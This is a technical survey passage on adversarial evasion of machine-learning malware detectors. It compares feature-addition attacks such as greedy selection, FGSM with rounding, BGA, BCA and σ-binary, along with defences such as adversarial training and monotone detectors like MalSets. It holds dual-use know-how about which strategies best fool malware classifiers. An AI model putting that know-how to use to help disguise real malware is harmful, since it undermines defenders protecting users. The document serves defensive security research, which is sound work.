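All the absent features move together along the path to an all-ones baseline, so a feature's integrated gradient does not measure the effect of adding that feature alone to the current application. If two features contribute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the attacker's objective, neither helps alone, but each gets an integrated gradient of magnitude 0.5. These scores could help an attacker find pairs that ordinary greedy selection misses, but the attacker could also waste additions on features whose partners they never add.

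The all-ones baseline is especially doubtful for malware. No application has anywhere near all 545,333 features, so most of the path passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data. The derivatives there may have little bearing on an application with 62 features and 20 additions.

Moving one feature at a time avoids this problem, and the integral then has a simple exact value:

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dxᵢ = F(xᵢ = 1) − F(xᵢ = 0)

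This is the change in output from adding the feature, which an attacker can measure by running the network once on the altered vector, so integrating is no more accurate than measuring. The shared path needs less computation because about 20 backward passes score every feature at once, whereas measuring would take a separate forward pass for each of the 233,700 permitted features.

As a compromise, the attack in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary slopes to shortlist 64 links, then averages each candidate's slope at the same five values as in the example above. The shortlist still depends on the slope at the starting value, so a feature like C would probably not make it.

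In the tests, the attack changed up to 5% of a graph's links before the classifier trained on it. Leaving out the shortlist and the averaging weakened the attack in seven of eight tests, raising the classifier's accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. In the other test, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Correcting the slopes thus made the attack slightly more effective on these graphs.

### Attacks that flip bits

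In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested four other ways to use derivatives on yes/no features. All four add features to raise the training loss for the label "malicious", without removing any the program started with.

- **FGSM with fixed rounding** takes repeated small steps with the fast gradient sign method, which lets features take values between 0 and 1. It then sets every feature above a fixed threshold to 1.
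- **FGSM with random rounding** draws a separate random threshold for each feature, so a feature that ends at 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.
- **Bit gradient ascent (BGA)** flips several features per step. It picks every feature whose derivative, in the direction of the flip, is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives.
- **Bit coordinate ascent (BCA)** flips only the feature with the largest derivative in the direction of the flip.

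For example, if three absent features have derivatives of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the root mean square is about 0.45. BGA adds the first two features together, while BCA adds only the second.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used Windows programs with 22,761 features, each recording whether the program uses a particular system function. Their network was 91.9% accurate, and the attacks ran for 50 steps. Podschwadt and Takabi later ran the same attacks on two Android datasets in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019). They used DREBIN, cut to 500 features, and APDS, which describes 398 applications by 330 permission features. The table shows the share of all malware that each network labelled benign, including malware it missed before any attack.

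| Attack | Windows programs | DREBIN, 500 features | APDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Greedy attack of Grosse and colleagues | 99.7% | 32.8% | 100% |
| FGSM, fixed rounding | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| FGSM, random rounding | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| BGA | 99.7% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| BCA | 41.7% | 12.7% | 13.7% |

No attack succeeded more often than greedy selection on any of the three networks. On the Windows programs, the FGSM versions and BGA matched its success rate, but they may have made larger changes, because they can add many features in one step and have no limit on the total. On DREBIN, the greedy attack added 1.89 features on average, while the FGSM versions changed 7.16 and succeeded less than half as often.

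Podschwadt and Takabi also tried adding features at random. This raised the rate on DREBIN only from 5.6% to 6.0%, so the derivatives clearly help in choosing which features to add. Removing features that pointed towards malware, which might be much harder for an attacker in practice, produced a rate of 25.4%, lower than the rate from adding benign features.

The greedy attack's 32.8% is low compared with the 2016 results. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that cutting the list to 500 features gave the attack fewer to choose from. They allowed up to 25 additions, so if the average of 1.89 additions includes failed attempts, most failures must have stopped early because no remaining feature had a positive derivative. Either no useful features were left, or their derivatives at 0 didn't show that adding them would help.

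### Why BCA falls behind

BCA's low success rates are puzzling because it should choose the same additions as the attack of Grosse and colleagues. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes Grosse's attack as differentiating the softmax output and BCA as differentiating the loss. With two classes, however, these derivatives differ only by a factor shared by every feature, so they rank the absent features identically, as JSMA-F and the training loss do. Vanishing derivatives are also unlikely to explain the low rates, because the FGSM versions use the same loss and fooled the Windows network 99.7% of the time.

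A more likely cause is how the published BCA formula handles features the program already has. The formula ranks removals alongside additions, then restores any original feature it removed. If a removal ranks above every addition, BCA removes the feature and puts it back, which leaves the vector unchanged. BCA then repeats the same choice at every remaining step. The greedy attack avoids this by ranking only absent features. Li and colleagues describe BCA as changing features only from 0 to 1, which would also prevent this, so implementations may differ.

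BGA's results vary even more, from 99.7% on the Windows programs to no effect on the two Android networks. The formula does not explain this, since BGA can flip other features in the same step and so does not stall in the same way. The two groups may have implemented BGA differently.

### Optimising first and rounding afterwards

Tests on feature vectors are still common. *DeepTrust* (2025), for example, describes a competition at the SaTML 2025 conference that assessed Android malware detectors partly under attacks on feature vectors. Newer attacks often optimise over fractional values and then convert the result to zeros and ones, which can make them much less effective.

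Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the loss from rounding on an undefended network with 10,000 DREBIN-type binary features. They ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which tends to make many small fractional changes. Rounding at 0.5, for example, discards every change smaller than 0.5. With the better of two common rounding methods, only 49.45% of the rounded vectors fooled the network.

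Their remedy is a greedy search that sorts the features by how far the optimiser moved them, flips them one at a time in that order, and stops as soon as the network outputs "benign". With this rounding, the same attack succeeded every time.

They also built an attack for yes/no features, σ-binary, which uses the smooth count of changes from σ-zero and applies the new rounding during the search. It fooled the undefended network on 94.75% of malware with at most 10 changes, and the median number of changes was 4. In the 2016 experiment, the greedy attack added between 10.5 and 17.8 features on average, depending on the network. The comparison is loose because the applications, networks and feature lists all differ, and σ-binary can remove features as well as add them. Still, it suggests that the greedy attack may make more changes than evasion requires.

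## Defending malware classifiers against added features

Grosse and colleagues tested three defences in the paper that introduced their attack on Android malware classifiers. Training on fewer features usually made the attack easier, while distillation and retraining gave limited protection. Later researchers trained networks against stronger attacks, or built detectors whose malware score never falls when a feature is added. These detectors resist every attack that only adds features, but they usually miss more unaltered malware.

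### Training on fewer features

The defence tests used networks with two layers of 200 units. Grosse and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded about 62% of the time against undefended networks. They hoped that a shorter feature list would make the network less sensitive and leave the attacker fewer features to add.

The first defenses tried were simple rules for removing features, such as dropping the largest groups of features or the features found in very few applications. Most of these rules raised the attack's success rate. Dropping the rarest features lowered it by about 8 percentage points in one case, but the improvement did not hold across networks. The worst rule kept only the 233,727 manifest features and raised the success rate to as much as 99%.

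The manifest rule probably did so badly because the attack adds only manifest features. An ordinary network also uses features from the program's code, which this attacker cannot change. A manifest-only network lacks those code features but still uses every feature the attacker can add.

A more careful method ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's presence or absence reveals about the class. Networks trained on up to about 1,600 of the most informative features either classified poorly or let the attack succeed at least 70% of the time. Grosse and colleagues explain that with fewer features, each one has more influence on the output. But the harm is smaller than a comparison with 62% suggests, because these networks trained on batches with 50% malware, and in the same paper the attack succeeded 69% of the time against an undefended network trained that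 way. With 1,700 features, the attack's success rate fell to about 60%, though similar networks gave very different results.

When the defense instead kept the least informative features, in the hope that many equally important ones would be harder to exploit, attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average. The influence of single features therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability. A network may also be easier to mislead when it has only weak evidence that a program is malicious, because the attacker has less evidence to outweigh.

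### Distillation and one round of retraining

Distillation had a larger effect. For networks trained with 40% malware, it cut the attack's success rate from 64% to 38.5% in the best case. But the distilled networks missed considerably more malware even without an attack, and with 50% malware in training, the share of benign applications flagged as malware rose from 4% to 6.4%.

The extra misses make the success rates harder to compare, because each rate counts only malware that the network detected before the attack. If a network already misses the less obvious malware, the attacker is left with harder cases. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore compares defences only on malware that all of them detect. Another solution is to count all missed malware, whether or not the attack caused the miss. By that count, the best distilled network would still miss less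 malware than the undefended one unless it missed about 46% before the attack.

More seriously, distillation may have stopped the attack only by making derivatives round to zero, as it did with images. Grosse and colleagues did not repeat the attack using derivatives of the logits, or test the distilled network on malware altered to fool an undistilled one, so their results cannot rule this out.

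Grosse and colleagues tested retraining by altering 20, 100 or 250 malicious applications to fool a network, then training the network on them for one more epoch. For the network originally trained with 30% malware, adding 100 samples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%. But adding 250 raised it to as much as 79% for networks trained with 30% or 40% malware. For the network trained with 50% malware, only adding 250 helped, lowering the rate from 69% to 68%. The researchers suggest that this network had fitted its training malware very closely and needed more examples to generalise.

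These differences may be mostly due to chance. For an undefended network trained with 30% malware, the paper gives a success rate of 63% in its attack results and 73% in its retraining results. That gap is larger than the best improvement from retraining.

As in the 2015 test on digits, one round of retraining gives limited protection because the attacker can compute new derivatives for the retrained network. Grosse and colleagues recommended repeating the retraining with fresh samples.

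### Training against an attack throughout

Al-Dujaili and colleagues made the attack part of every training step. Their method looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x̄ in S(x) of L(θ, x̄, y) ]

where L is the training loss and y the true label. For malware, S(x) contains every vector that keeps all of x's features and may add others. At each step, an attack searches S(x) for a version with a high loss, and the network trains on that version instead of the original. Benign programs stay unchanged, since their authors have no reason to disguise them.

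They trained one Windows malware detector with each of their four attacks and a fifth with the greedy attack of Grosse and colleagues, then ran all five attacks on every detector. The table shows the share of test malware that each detector labelled benign.

| Attack used in training | No attack | FGSM, fixed rounding | FGSM, random rounding | BGA | BCA | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
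| FGSM, fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| FGSM, random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Greedy | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Every network resisted the attack it had trained on, but often not other attacks. Training with fixed rounding gave almost no protection against the greedy attack. After training with the greedy attack, both FGSM versions still fooled the network on 69.3% of malware. Training with random rounding protected best against other attacks, although the greedy attack still succeeded on about a third of malware.

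The BCA result seems odd because BCA and the greedy attack should choose the same additions. Random rounding produced about four times as many distinct malware vectors during training as ordinary training did, but BCA produced no increase. This fits the earlier explanation that the published BCA formula can get stuck, which would have left the network few new examples to learn from.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of examples makes a network more robust, but their results only partly support this. Fixed rounding produced 2.6 times as many distinct vectors as ordinary training, while the greedy attack produced only 1.6 times as many. Yet the network trained with fixed rounding did much worse against its most successful attack than the network trained with the greedy attack did against its own.

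Random rounding, which produced the most robust network, reduced overall accuracy by only 0.6 points but raised the share of benign programs flagged as malware from 8.2% to 11.8%.

### Stronger attacks on the trained networks

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later used σ-binary, their attack for yes/no features, to test this kind of training on 10,000 Android features. They also tested AT-MaxMA, which trains a network against a mixture of attacks, and PAD-SMA, which combines such training with a second network that flags suspicious inputs.

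| Defence | Success within 10 changes | Within 50 | No limit | Benign applications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| Training with random rounding | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

The column for unlimited changes provides little information about the defences because σ-binary can remove features as well as add them. With no limit, it could give malware the exact feature list of a benign application. Training clearly helped in the limited tests, which are more informative. Random rounding raised the median number of changes from 4 to 10, and AT-MaxMA raised it to 30.

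Four other defences added a detector of suspicious inputs but did not train against attacks. When the attack took the detector into account, all four failed on more than 90% of malware within 10 changes. PAD-SMA's second network also looked much stronger when the attacker did not know about it. The attack then succeeded 3.32% of the time, compared with 94.56% when the attacker knew.

False alarms matter more in practice than these tests suggest, because half the applications in the dataset were malicious. In a collection where one application in ten is malware, a detector that flags 10% of benign applications would raise 90 false alarms for every 100 malicious applications it examined.

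### From a feature list to a working program

A feature-level attack produces a list of zeros and ones, and there may be no working program with exactly that list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that alter the program itself:

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain kinds of change, such as adding code without removing any.
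2. **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do what it did before, which the attacker checks with a set of tests.
3. **Plausibility.** The result must look like an ordinary program to a person who inspects it.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any clean-up that the defender applies before classification.

Grosse and colleagues add features to a program's manifest, which preserves the program's behavior, but these additions may not survive preprocessing. An analysis tool can detect permissions that a program requests but never uses, and a defender can discard them before the classifier runs. The attack is therefore less of a threat to a system that includes this step than its success on feature lists suggests.

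Changes to a program also have side effects. A new component may depend on others, each of which can add features of its own. If the attacker wants to change the feature list x by δ, the finished program has the list

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features. The attacker generally cannot predict their effect in advance, and they may move the score in either direction. An attack that only just succeeds on the feature list can therefore fail on the program, or a failed one can succeed by luck.

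Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a program-level attack can exist only if a feature-level attack exists within the same constraints. A defender who proves that no permitted change to the feature list fools a detector has therefore also ruled out program-level attacks. Showing that one particular feature-level attack fails does not rule them out.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" tested an attack that only adds code, using about 170,000 Android applications from 2017 and 2018. The attack evaded both the linear classifier DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly across features. Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change more features, but the paper argues that a limit on the number of changed features matters less for real programs than for feature lists. Producing an altered application took a few minutes on average.

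Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that earlier evaluations had overstated the success of program-level attacks, because many altered applications failed to build or no longer worked properly.

### Greedy attacks in recent evaluations

The 2025 SaTML competition tested changes to feature lists and changes to real applications in separate tracks. Entrants could flag at most 1% of benign applications. None of the defences in the table from Jafari and Shameli-Sendi would have met that limit at the tested settings, though a stricter threshold could reduce false alarms.

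The winner, *DeepTrust*, passes each application through a sequence of differently trained networks until one makes the decision. It beat the next-best entry by a relative margin of up to 266% on altered feature lists and up to 217% on altered applications. Its designers argue that the sequence makes the output unpredictable, which hinders attacks that improve step by step. But unpredictable outputs can hide a weakness without removing it. In the feature track, the attacker could see the detector's scores but had limited knowledge of its design, so an attack built against the sequence would be a harder test.

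Herzog and colleagues compared five attacks in November 2026, using 224,965 applications from Google Play. They trained detectors on applications from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled applications, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest attack was greedy, like JSMA, which they did not test. It adds up to 100 pieces of benign code, at each step choosing the one that lowers the malware score most. The table gives average success rates against detectors whose malware score can fall when a feature is added.

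| How the attack chooses additions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Greedily, with full knowledge of the detector | 96.4% |
| At random, keeping only additions that lower the score | 89.5% |
| At random, from additions the detector can see | 82.8% |
| At random, from all additions | 62.3% |
| By a search guided by the detector's scores | 61.3% |

Random choice was highly successful here, but in the earlier test by Podschwadt and Takabi, random additions barely affected a DREBIN network. The later attack could add far more features, because the attacker could add 100 pieces of code and each piece can bring several features. Herzog and colleagues call this a high-dose stress test. They calculated the results from the known feature effects of each piece, without rebuilding every application, so some successful combinations might not work as programs.

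### Detectors that added features cannot fool

A detector is monotone if adding a feature can never lower its malware score. Suppose a program's malicious features contribute a total of +3 to its score, and the detector flags anything above zero. An attacker can evade detection by adding three benign features that contribute −1 each. This is impossible if no feature can contribute a negative amount, because added features then never lower the score, including any added as side effects of the attacker's changes.

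The simplest way to make a neural network monotone is to forbid negative weights. Herzog and colleagues tried this on the network design of Grosse and colleagues. They measured performance without an attack using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1 without attack | Success of greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Grosse and colleagues | 37.5% | 100% |
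| Same, no negative weights in the output layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| Same, no negative weights anywhere | 13.1% | 0% |
| Maximum-based network, ordinary output layer | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

Restricting only the output layer gave no protection, because added features could still cancel malicious evidence in earlier layers. Restricting every layer blocked the attack but cut the F1 score by almost two thirds. With every layer restricted, no feature can count as evidence that an application is harmless, even when the feature is genuine.

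MalSets, the researchers' own detector, loses less. It converts each feature separately into a list of 200 numbers, then takes the largest value in each position across all the application's features. For example, if two features give (3, 0) and (1, 2), the result is (3, 2). Adding a third feature can raise these numbers but cannot lower them. The output layer has no negative weights, so raising any of the numbers cannot lower the malware score. The network that converts the features can still have negative weights.

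The output layer is essential because, if its weights are ordinary, an attacker can raise a number that counts towards "benign". The greedy attack fooled the otherwise similar network this way 96.5% of the time.

MalSets also reads features as text, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. This matters for monotone detectors because, when a benign application contains all the features of a malicious one, they must give it at least as high a score. This seems to happen for 32% of malware with the usual list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when the detector can read every feature.

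The guarantee covers only malware that the detector flags before the attack. It does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features, and it does not prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

Whether monotonicity is worthwhile depends on how often attackers adapt. Herzog and colleagues also used the greedy attack to alter all new malware from January 2022 onwards, and included the altered applications in the monthly updates. This is close to the repeated retraining that Grosse and colleagues recommended. It reduced the attack's success against their network from 100% to 55.4%, but the network's F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.4%. The F1 score of the maximum-based network with an ordinary output layer fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. MalSets stayed at 38.4%, the highest score of any detector in that test.
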